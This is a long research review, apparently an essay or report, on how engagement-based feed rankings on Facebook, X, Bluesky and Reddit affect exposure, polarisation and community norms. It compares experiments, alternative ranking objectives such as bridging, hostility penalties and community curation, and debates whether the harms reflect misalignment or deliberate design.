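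Posts by accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). But the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote one of those posts were slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15). The figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause part of this misalignment between the ranking and its users. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replying and fit was slightly negative (−0.07). When someone replies to object to a post, this can lead the model to predict more replies to similar posts. X's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like, and the 2026 weights still count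 it ten times as heavily.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that the researchers recorded, about 65 of the 961 events they analysed. The audit was also observational. People may flatter themselves in a survey about values, so some of the gap could reflect a general difference between how they describe themselves and how they behave, with or without a ranking.

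### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta ran the largest randomised tests of feeds during the 2020 US presidential election, on Facebook and Instagram. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December. The other participants kept the normal ranking.

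People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

On this evidence, Facebook's ranking gave more exposure to uncivil posts and less to untrustworthy sources. Engagement predictions may have raised uncivil posts while demotions lowered posts from unreliable publishers, but the experiment can't confirm this because it compared two complete feeds.

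None of this measurably changed polarisation or other key political attitudes over the three months. Guess saw "limited evidence that these effects impacted people's political attitudes", according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Two related experiments had similar results. The first removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users. *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from Moody College of Communication, reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, without significantly affecting polarisation. It also left people knowing less about the news. The second reduced posts from like-minded sources, which didn't change political attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

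Facebook's researchers had warned internally that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. Consistent with that warning, removing reshares in the experiment cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. But those sources had supplied only 2.6% of the average feed, so the cut removed fewer than one post in a hundred.

Five social scientists began a dispute over the chronological-feed study in September 2024 with a letter in *Science* (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). They pointed out that Meta had changed the normal feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, some meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The changes altered the ranking that the control group saw, and the study had not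 reported them.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's normal feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November, and overlapped with Guess and colleagues' experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the normal feed's share is 59. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, affected only the normal feed and lasted throughout the experiment, the normal feed would have stood at 78 without them, 22% below the chronological feed. If they applied only from 3 November, it would have stood at about 68, or 32% below. Both gaps are smaller than the published 41% but in the same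 direction.

These figures could be too high or too low. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumours might have hidden part of the changes' effect. Still, Bagchi and colleagues are right that readers couldn't safely assume the result described Facebook's feed in ordinary times. Meta later reversed the changes. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking might have produced different results.

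The emergency changes are a weaker explanation for the lack of an effect on attitudes. They widened the difference in untrustworthy news between the two feeds, which should have made any effect of such news easier to detect, although they may have made the feeds more alike in other ways. A likelier explanation is that the participants had used ranked feeds for years. If a feed influences people early on, removing it for three months may not undo that influence.

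### Switching X's algorithm on

An experiment on X tested that possibility by also moving people in the other direction. In 2023 the site let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. About a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed before the experiment, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The researchers worked without X's cooperation.

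Several hundred participants installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The ranked feed contained far more popular posts and far fewer from news organisations.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Average comments per post | 145 | 722 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
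| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure of engagement. Their political views also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Republicans and independents appear to account for these changes, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

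Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one differed from those who stayed by 0.02 SD on the same index, which is indistinguishable from zero and consistent with the Meta result.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. After the switch to the ranked feed, 11.7% of users followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the users who switched had gone back to a chronological feed, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the accounts they had already found, so turning off the algorithm did not remove all of its influence.

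This is a good reason not to read the Meta experiments as proof that ranking has no political effect, but it doesn't fully explain them. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the others. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may still differ in ways nobody measured, such as a dislike of being steered. The estimates for switching the ranking on also depend on about 1,200 people, and the estimates of which accounts people followed depend on only 556.

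The experiment also doesn't show that engagement-based ranking favours conservatives in general. It tested X's algorithm as the company ran it in mid-2023, and X has since replaced much of that system. The ranked posts attracted about five times as many likes and comments, as one would expect if X selected them by predicted engagement. But the researchers can't tell how much of the political tilt came from those predictions and how much from the company's other choices. They note that earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the platform.

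Switching in either direction had no measurable effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party's supporters). The Meta experiments found no change in polarisation either. A targeted change may have more effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered affective polarisation by moving particular kinds of hostile post up or down within X's ranked feed.

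### Rankings that researchers could rebuild

Reddit's older ranking code was public, which made a different kind of test possible. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) examines whether ranking posts by predicted comments would lead people to less credible publishers. The study uses Reddit's largest community for American political news, where members post and discuss articles.

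Posts near the top are there partly because they are easy to comment on, so comparing them with lower posts wouldn't isolate the effect of position. Moehring instead recalculated each post's ranking score from the code and looked at moments when one post's score just overtook another's. The two posts swap places although almost nothing about them has changed, so any sudden difference in comments must come from position. He found that moving from second place to first brings a post 43.6% more comments. He then modelled who comments on what, and used the model to estimate what would happen under rankings that Reddit had never tried.

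In the model, a personalised ranking that maximises comments leads members who tend towards less credible publishers to see and discuss even more articles from those publishers, while members who usually discuss articles from credible publishers continue to do so. An average across the whole community would largely hide this difference. The share of negative comments also rises slightly, and most for members who prefer low-credibility publishers.

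Moehring also estimated that correcting this by ranking purely for engagement with credible publishers would cut total engagement by 5.0%. A compromise between this and ranking for total engagement would cut total engagement by 2.0% and raise the average user's share of engagement with credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible improvement. These are predictions from a model of one subreddit, not results from a trial. Moehring chose publisher credibility as the standard because advertisers and policymakers care about it, but the subreddit's members may judge articles by something else.

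For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) built a small news site. Participants stated their position on a topic such as immigration, chose one of ten articles about the same event, and reported whether they would like or share it. The articles ran from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), with two at each of the five positions.

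A click raised an article's popularity by 1. If the reader also liked or shared the article, its popularity rose by 1 + η, where η is the extra reward for active engagement. A second setting, λ, controlled personalisation. Everyone saw the same list at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 the left, centre and right groups each had their own list, unaffected by the other groups' clicks.

The parameter η sets how many clicks each share is worth in the ranking. Suppose 80 people click on a moderate article and two of them share it, while 20 people with stronger views click on an extreme one and five share it. With η = 0, the moderate article leads by 80 to 20. With η = 100, the value used in the experiments, the moderate article scores 80 + 200 = 280 and the extreme one scores 20 + 500 = 520. The extreme article then moves to the top, where more people will click on it, including moderates who tend to pick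 whatever comes first.

D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated these habits from 432 people who saw randomly ordered lists, then simulated how rankings would develop. In a second experiment, new participants' choices updated the lists in real time. The researchers measured extremism as the average distance of the chosen articles from the centre, which would be 1.2 if people chose at random. They measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of left-wing and right-wing users. They conclude that rewarding active engagement and personalising the lists increases both extremism and polarisation.

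This design captures a feedback loop that most field experiments miss, because each participant's clicks change what the next one sees. However, the live experiment compared only a version with neither the reward nor personalisation and a version with both at full strength, so only the simulations can separate their effects. Participants also had to choose an article, whereas people scrolling through a real feed can ignore them all. The experiment measured what participants read but did not measure their beliefs.

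### Exposure changes more than attitudes

The table sets the main results beside the baselines they depend on.

| Study | Platform | Design | Baseline | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Users rated tweets from two rankings | Chronological feed | Anger in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | As above | Chronological feed | Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 SD |
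| Northwestern University | Bluesky, 2024 | Random assignment, 8 weeks | Chronological feed | Outrage and political posts shown | About +37% before the election, nearly +80% after |
| Epstein and colleagues | X, 2024 | Observational audit | Posts by followed accounts | Match between promoted values and users' own | −0.15 correlation |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Random assignment, 3 months | Normal ranked feed | Polarisation after a switch to chronological | No detectable change |
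| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Random assignment, 7 weeks | Chronological feed | Conservative attitudes after switching ranking on | +0.12 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Random assignment, 7 weeks | Ranked feed | Conservative attitudes after switching ranking off | No detectable change |
| Moehring | Reddit politics community | Model fitted to a natural experiment | Reddit's own ranking | Credibility of news users discuss | Wider gap between users |
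| D'Ignazi and colleagues | Purpose-built news site, 2025 | Lists updated by participants' choices | Clicks only, same list for all | Extremism and polarisation of articles read | Both higher |

The findings on exposure are the most consistent. Twitter's own ranking and a purpose-built one on Bluesky both showed more angry or outraged political posts than a chronological feed would, and Facebook's ranking favoured uncivil content. The exception is untrustworthy news on Facebook, which Meta was working to limit at the time, so a company evidently can make its feed suppress particular material when it chooses to.

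Effects on attitudes are smaller and depend on the attitude measured. On X, users' opinions on current events shifted, but their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not. Opinions on current events may be easier to influence because people have had less time to form them.

### What users think their community accepts

Experiments have rarely measured community norms, and the few that come close have asked people about their perceptions. In the Bluesky experiment, users with the engagement-based feed overestimated how hostile people in their network were to the other party. They were also less accurate in judging how acceptable others found toxic posts.

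The university's two accounts give opposite directions for the second error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", so they thought their network more tolerant than it was. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought it less tolerant than it was, and adds Brady's suggestion that toxic posts tend to attract objections, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. Kellogg Insight's version is probably correct. Northwestern also says the researchers hadn't expected the direction they found, and Brady had previously argued that exposure to heated content makes people think others are more accepting of extreme views, so the surprising result would be that users thought their network less tolerant.

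It matters which is right, because members who believe that the group tolerates insults have less reason to object to them. If they instead believe that the group disapproves, they may feel supported in objecting, even when the feed is full of insults. In that case, a feed could make a community look worse than it is without weakening the norm.

The preprint *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested perceptions in four more tightly controlled studies, with 7,295 participants and a simulated feed. Engagement-based ranking filled the feed with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this was associated with a stronger intention to post it. A "bridging" algorithm reduced these posts but caused people to underestimate how common some of them were.

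The simulated feed and the Bluesky experiment don't necessarily conflict, since people can think that insults are common and also think that most others dislike them. The results do differ on behaviour. Participants in the simulation intended to post more of this material, while users on Bluesky didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. People don't always act on their stated intentions, and eight weeks may be too short for behaviour to change. The Bluesky experiment also changed what people read without changing who saw their own posts, so users who posted outrage gained no extra readers and had no new reward to learn from.

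Neither study measured how a community enforces its norms through what members report, what moderators remove and which newcomers get corrected. The r/popular studies counted removed comments but couldn't assign posts to the front page at random. An experiment on enforcement would have to assign whole communities, rather than individual members, to different rankings.

A convincing test therefore needs many communities. Suppose moderators remove 5% of comments on average, and the rate varies between communities with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 20 communities on each ranking, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as 5% to 7.7%. With 100 on each, it would have the same chance of detecting a rise as small as 5% to 6.2%. Adding members to the same communities would help little, because the number of communities limits the precision. Accounting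 for each community's removal rate before the change would help more, and a platform that hosts thousands of groups already has those records.

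## What happens when the ranking objective is changed

Most of the experiments on real feeds compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, but a platform has other options. A value model is a weighted sum, so engineers can add a term for something other than engagement or replace the engagement terms. The new term might use survey answers, ratings of quality, approval from people who usually disagree, a classifier that detects hostility, or the judgement of community members. All are proxies, and people who post have a reason to exploit any proxy that affects their reach.

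### Asking users what they want

A platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer surveys, so it trains a model on the replies to predict what everyone else would have said, then adds the prediction to the post's ranking score.

The weight on this term matters as much as the question. In the first example of X's scoring formula, Post B outscored Post A by 0.170 to 0.097 because it was more likely to draw a reply. Suppose the viewer has a 60% chance of calling Post A worth their time and a 30% chance of saying the same about Post B. Post A moves ahead only if the survey term has a weight above 0.24. With a lower weight, these two posts would stay in the same order, even though the platform could truthfully say that it considers users' satisfaction.

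The wording of the question also affects what the feed selects. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with those based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But recommendations that matched their ideals left them feeling better off and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform that judged the two systems by clicks would have kept the one that users valued less afterwards. The greater willingness to return is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that adding "non-engagement signals", such as survey answers, to a ranking can improve retention.

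Ranking by stated preferences may also reinforce echo chambers. Milli and colleagues' re-ranked feeds contained fewer tweets from political opponents, which suggests this risk. Asking users about their ideals might weaken the effect, since someone who doesn't want another post from the other party may still think they ought to read even-handed reporting. But combining members' individual wishes won't necessarily keep them hearing from each other, even if the community wants that.

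People who post can't easily fake survey answers, because the platform chooses whom to ask. But they can write posts that readers feel they should approve of, such as worthy appeals that few finish. User controls such as "not interested" are easier to abuse. An organised group can press the button on everything a disliked member posts, and a model that learns from those presses may also show the member's posts to fewer people outside the group.

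### Quality and an editor's mix

Platforms can't measure quality directly, but they can estimate it from ratings of publishers or with classifiers trained on experts' labels. They can then add the estimate to the ranking score or reserve places in the feed for material that meets a standard. Publishers can respond by meeting a rating's formal criteria without improving their journalism, and a fixed list of approved outlets excludes good newcomers.

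A news publisher has a simpler option, because its editors already decide what mix of subjects readers should see. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, describe a way to add that decision to an existing ranking without retraining the model. If each article belongs to one category, the rule is:

New score = predicted probability of a click × (target share of category ÷ current share of category)

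Suppose crime makes up 30% of what the model recommends and the editors want 18%. Opinion makes up 2%, and they want 3%. The rule multiplies the scores of crime articles by 0.6 and those of opinion articles by 1.5. A crime story with an 8% chance of a click then scores 4.8, and an opinion piece with a 4% chance scores 6. The publisher can also blend the old and new scores.

Kruse and colleagues tested the rule on past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Moving recommendations towards the mix of articles that editors had put forward made the model slightly better at predicting clicks, while giving every category an equal share generally made it worse. The method worked better on the overall mix than on individual readers' lists. With the editors' mix as the target, the average mismatch in a reader's top ten (where zero is a perfect match) fell only from 3.80 to 3.42, while an older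 method reduced it to 0.50. No readers saw the new lists, so the test didn't measure how they would respond.

When editors set targets only for categories, the system still chooses the articles within each category by predicted clicks. An editor who wants more opinion pieces might get the most provocative ones.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to groups that often disagree. Suppose a community has 80 members from one political camp and 20 from the other. The table compares overall approval with a simple bridging score, which is the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

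| | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 70% | 5% | 57% | 5% |
| Post B | 45% | 40% | 44% | 40% |

A majority vote favours Post A, which almost everyone in the smaller group dislikes, while the bridging score favours Post B. X's Community Notes, which adds readers' corrections to misleading posts, uses the same principle to choose which notes to display. Meta once used bridging as a signal for ranking comments.

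Those systems rely on people's reactions, but a platform can also predict approval from a post's text. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested rankings of this kind in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. In one, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post. A post qualified if it scored at least 3 with both. Two other rankings used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that detect reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.

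People could game each version differently. Someone could run accounts that pose as members of the opposing camp and approve chosen posts. If the platform judges the text, authors can learn to sound compassionate, or have a language model do it for them. Stray and colleagues found a similar weakness in a classifier for nuance, which had mostly learned to detect long comments, and dropped it before any author could exploit it.

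Bridging also depends on which divide the platform chooses. Democrats and Republicans might equally approve of a comment that compliments the author of a horror story on r/NoSleep, but the moderators would still remove it. To capture that norm, the bridging score would have to compare regulars with newcomers, and even then it would favour whatever both groups liked.

### Moving hostile posts down

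A platform can subtract points for a bad quality instead of rewarding a good one. The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test of this approach on X. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

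The 1,256 people who completed the study in the summer of 2024 were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. A browser extension left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

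| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the study (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth when asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger when asked within the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The changes in anger, and similar ones in sadness, had faded by the final survey. The effects on warmth are more convincing because reducing and increasing exposure moved it in opposite directions, though both intervals for the final survey come close to zero. The two effects are surprisingly similar in size, given that one treatment removed nearly all the hostile posts and the other added less than a quarter. The added posts agreed with the participant's own politics, which may have strengthened their effect,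 but the estimates are too imprecise to establish how the effect depends on the amount of exposure.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. With fewer hostile posts in their feeds, people liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% and reposted 0.46% instead of 0.74%, so a small loss of engagement remains possible. In a further analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore have promoted hostile posts in these feeds mainly because it promoted political posts in general.

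An author could get round the penalty by expressing three of the eight attitudes instead of four. The classifier might also miss attitudes expressed through sarcasm or coded language. A community may object if the penalty catches members who are angry about a real abuse of power.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested more alternatives for longer. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between groups, and expert judges helped to select three. The team added two more, partly funded by Jigsaw, that used Jigsaw's classifiers. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the rankings to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers. The 9,386 participants included a control group that kept each platform's own ranking.

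The five rankings were:

- Uprank Bridging, which reordered posts and comments by the average of Jigsaw's six positive qualities
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which used the same average but subtracted points for insults, threats, moral outrage, fearmongering and similar qualities
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat
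- Diverse Approval, which replaced political and social posts with ones that the language model expected both parties to value
- Add News, which inserted posts from 95 news organisations that two rating services considered reliable, up to 15% of the feed

The two Jigsaw rankings did not use predicted engagement, but they could reorder only the first 50 or so posts that the platform had already selected, so engagement still influenced which posts were available.

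Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.051. The polarisation index combined ratings of how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. In the table, polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, the last three columns give the change in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level. The intervals were calculated from the published standard errors.

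| Ranking | Polarisation (95% interval) | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
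| Add News | −0.044* (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarisation point the same way, but the experiment was too small to establish which ranking worked best. It also doesn't show that bridging needs a penalty for toxicity. Of the two bridging versions, only the one with the penalty had a significant effect, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

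The effect is small in everyday terms. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of 40, and this change wasn't significant at the 5% level. People became slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so a drop of 1.5 degrees would reverse two and a half years of growth. That figure reflects how slowly the gap grows as much as how strongly the rankings affect it.

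Social trust rose slightly. Well-being, empathy, political knowledge and support for political violence did not measurably change, and even people who received extra news scored no better on a news quiz. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level, so the polarisation finding needs replication. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes it more credible.

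The headline claim about engagement is less secure. Stray and colleagues report that the five rankings together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, and increased it on X by 0.32, from a base of about three minutes. But they give the same figures, to within a thousandth of a minute, for the two Jigsaw rankings alone. Simple averages of the five separate estimates are −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X, which suggests that the published totals may describe only the Jigsaw rankings. The separate estimates still support the modest conclusion that several rankings reduced use of Facebook, some increased use of X, and none caused use to collapse.

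Users had slightly worse experiences on average, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that included learning something useful and seeing something that affected them badly. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the difference. Both put unfamiliar sources into people's feeds, and political news may be unpleasant to read. A ranking can therefore reduce people's hostility to their opponents while making them enjoy the platform less.

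More than 250,000 people started the recruitment survey, and 3.7% of those who completed it ended up in the sample. These people were willing to install research software and leave it running, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 completed the final survey, though people dropped out at similar rates with and without the new rankings. The final survey took place in January, three to four months after the new rankings began, so "six months" refers to the length of the whole experiment.

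The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform would see larger effects because it could change those feeds, less polarised users would share less polarising material, and people who post would adapt to the new incentives. The claim about phones is probably right. People who post might adapt by writing more constructively or by learning what the classifiers reward, and the experiment gave them no reason to do either.

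### Letting a community choose its judges

None of the five rankings used a particular community's norms. Cura, a system by He and colleagues, is designed to do so by predicting which posts a community's chosen "curators" would upvote. An administrator might choose a few experts, representatives of different groups, or every member who has voted at least five times. The administrator also sets a threshold, usually 50%. A post appears in the main feed if more than that share of curators have upvoted it or are predicted to. Other posts wait in a less visible "backstage" area.

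Cura's model learns whose votes tend to match each curator's. Suppose a curator of a technology forum nearly always agrees with Ana and disagrees with Ben. If Ana upvotes a new post, the model raises its estimate of the chance that the curator would too. An upvote from Ben has little effect on the estimate or lowers it. Because the model predicts their votes, curators don't have to read every submission.

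He and colleagues trained and tested the model on nearly two million votes from 18 subreddits, cast by users who had made their votes public. In a test with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, it predicted 82% correctly, compared with 66% for a method that always predicted the majority's vote. It was about as accurate for votes that went against the majority as for votes that agreed with it. For people with only one vote in the training data, accuracy fell to 62%, which is a problem for a community that wants to include members who rarely vote.

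The researchers also estimated how many rule-breaking posts would reach the feed of r/teenagers. They counted only violations of the "macro" norms that most of Reddit shares.

| Who decides | Posts that break a shared norm (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Reddit's ordinary votes | 5.60% (4.49 to 6.89) |
| All members with at least five votes | 3.51% (2.36 to 5.0) |
| Members who also upvote posts in r/LesbianActually | 2.48% (1.39 to 4.05) |

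He et al. say that curation can halve antisocial content, but only with a carefully chosen group of curators or a stricter threshold. With all active members as curators, the reduction was a little over a third. Both figures were calculated from old votes. Nobody used Cura to run a live community, where members might vote differently once they knew what their votes did.

The measure doesn't test local norms, though the system could learn them. He et al. note that the system could predict moderators' decisions instead of upvotes. On r/NoSleep, that would let the system learn from removals of friendly comments that a hostility classifier would never flag.

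A curator group may also entrench itself. Cura gradually gives less influence to people whose votes don't help to predict the curators' opinions. This protects the feed from trolls, but it also reduces the influence of members who sincerely disagree. If their posts stay backstage, few people see them, and the community is less likely to notice that its tastes have changed. In He and colleagues' tests, members of r/Feminism and r/MensRights produced very different versions of r/teenagers, so whoever appoints the curators has a lot of power. The researchers suggest elections and a balance of viewpoints. Fixed terms would also help, as would showing everyone a few randomly chosen backstage posts.

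Manipulation is also possible. In a test by He et al., the users most similar to a curator all voted against the curator's real opinion, and the model eventually reversed its prediction. They argue that a small group can't change the model's predictions by voting dishonestly, because its votes will stop matching the curators'. But a patient attacker could build up a record of agreement first and then use it.

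### Choosing a measure and checking it

A community's members need to agree on what to measure before they can put their values into a formula. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* recommends involving the people the ranking affects, and describes a practical method in which researchers pick pairs of posts that differ in one respect, such as how informative they are, and ask people which should rank higher. If members of a support group consistently rank a kind reply above a better-informed one, the weights should reflect that, even if an expert would prefer a different order.

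In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) proposes using measures of community well-being as goals for both ranking algorithms and the teams that build them. This would require identifying who is affected, choosing a measure with them, using it in the ranking formula or to judge managers' performance, and revising it if the results disappoint. Managers' goals matter because a team whose bonuses depend on how much time users spend on the platform can outweigh a well-being term in the formula by raising the other weights.

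Stray cites Facebook as a platform that appears to have adopted well-being measures in 2017. But a measure chosen for a good purpose is still subject to Goodhart's law, as MSI showed the following year, so a platform has to keep checking whether the measure still tracks what people wanted from it.

Short experiments are poor at detecting small harms that add up. Suppose a platform makes twenty changes in a year, and each raises time spent by 0.5% and lowers satisfaction by 0.1%. Every test would favour the change, because a 0.1% fall is too small to notice. Together, the changes would raise time spent by about 10% and lower satisfaction by about 2%. A long-term holdout can detect the combined effect. The platform keeps a small random group on the old ranking for a year or more and compares it with everyone else. A longer test also allows time for the novelty of a new feed to wear off. Stray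 and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust.

Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source recommendation tools for Bluesky and related apps. It will let people choose prosocial feeds on their phones as well as their computers. It has no results yet. If enough readers use such a feed, authors will have a reason to write for it, and researchers could see whether those authors become more constructive or only get better at satisfying the classifiers.

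A holdout would detect that change only if it kept whole communities on the old ranking. Leaving at least one measure, such as a regular survey of members and moderators, out of the formula would also help, because neither the ranking nor the people posting would then be optimising for it.

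## Whether this is misalignment or a design problem

Some alternative rankings reduce hostility with little loss of activity on a platform, but the large platforms haven't adopted them. There are three common explanations. The misalignment view is that feeds optimise the wrong quantity because companies can't easily specify or measure the right one. The design view is that a feed does roughly what its owner wants, so the fault lies in the business model and the product. The demand view is that feeds show quarrels and scandals because people look at them.

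The remedy depends on the cause. If the objective was badly chosen, engineers could correct it. If the company profits from that objective, someone outside the company has to give it a reason to change. If users simply want the material that erodes community norms, neither approach will achieve much.

### An objective that leaves something out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses social media as an example of what happens when a machine pursues a badly specified goal. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable as well as by learning what they like. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes formalises a similar worry, and Stray proposes ranking by measures of community well-being to try to restore what the objective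 leaves out.

Lerman (2026) makes an unusually broad version of the argument in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and the goals of the people whose behaviour it predicts. She calls it functional because the systems "perform as designed".

Lerman describes three mechanisms. First, models learn to predict quick, emotional reactions best, because these are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements. Second, those reactions become training data, and the feedback loop amplifies small early differences. Third, across millions of users, the loop produces effects that nobody chose, such as polarisation and mistaken beliefs about what other people accept.

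An example illustrates her point about predictability. Suppose an angry post and a thoughtful post would each draw comments from 5% of a group of 1,000 people. For the angry post, the model correctly predicts a 20% chance of commenting for 200 members and a 1.25% chance for the other 800. For the thoughtful post, it can't distinguish likely commenters from the rest, so it predicts 5% for everyone. If a post needs a predicted chance of 10% to reach the top of a feed, the angry post gets there for 200 people and the thoughtful one for nobody, although both are equally good at drawing comments.

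Lerman's paper synthesises other research and contains no new data. It is more convincing about what feeds select than about their social effects. She attributes rising polarisation and worsening adolescent mental health partly to feeds, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems. The experiments on Facebook and YouTube also found little effect on polarisation over weeks or months.

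### A system that does what its owner wants

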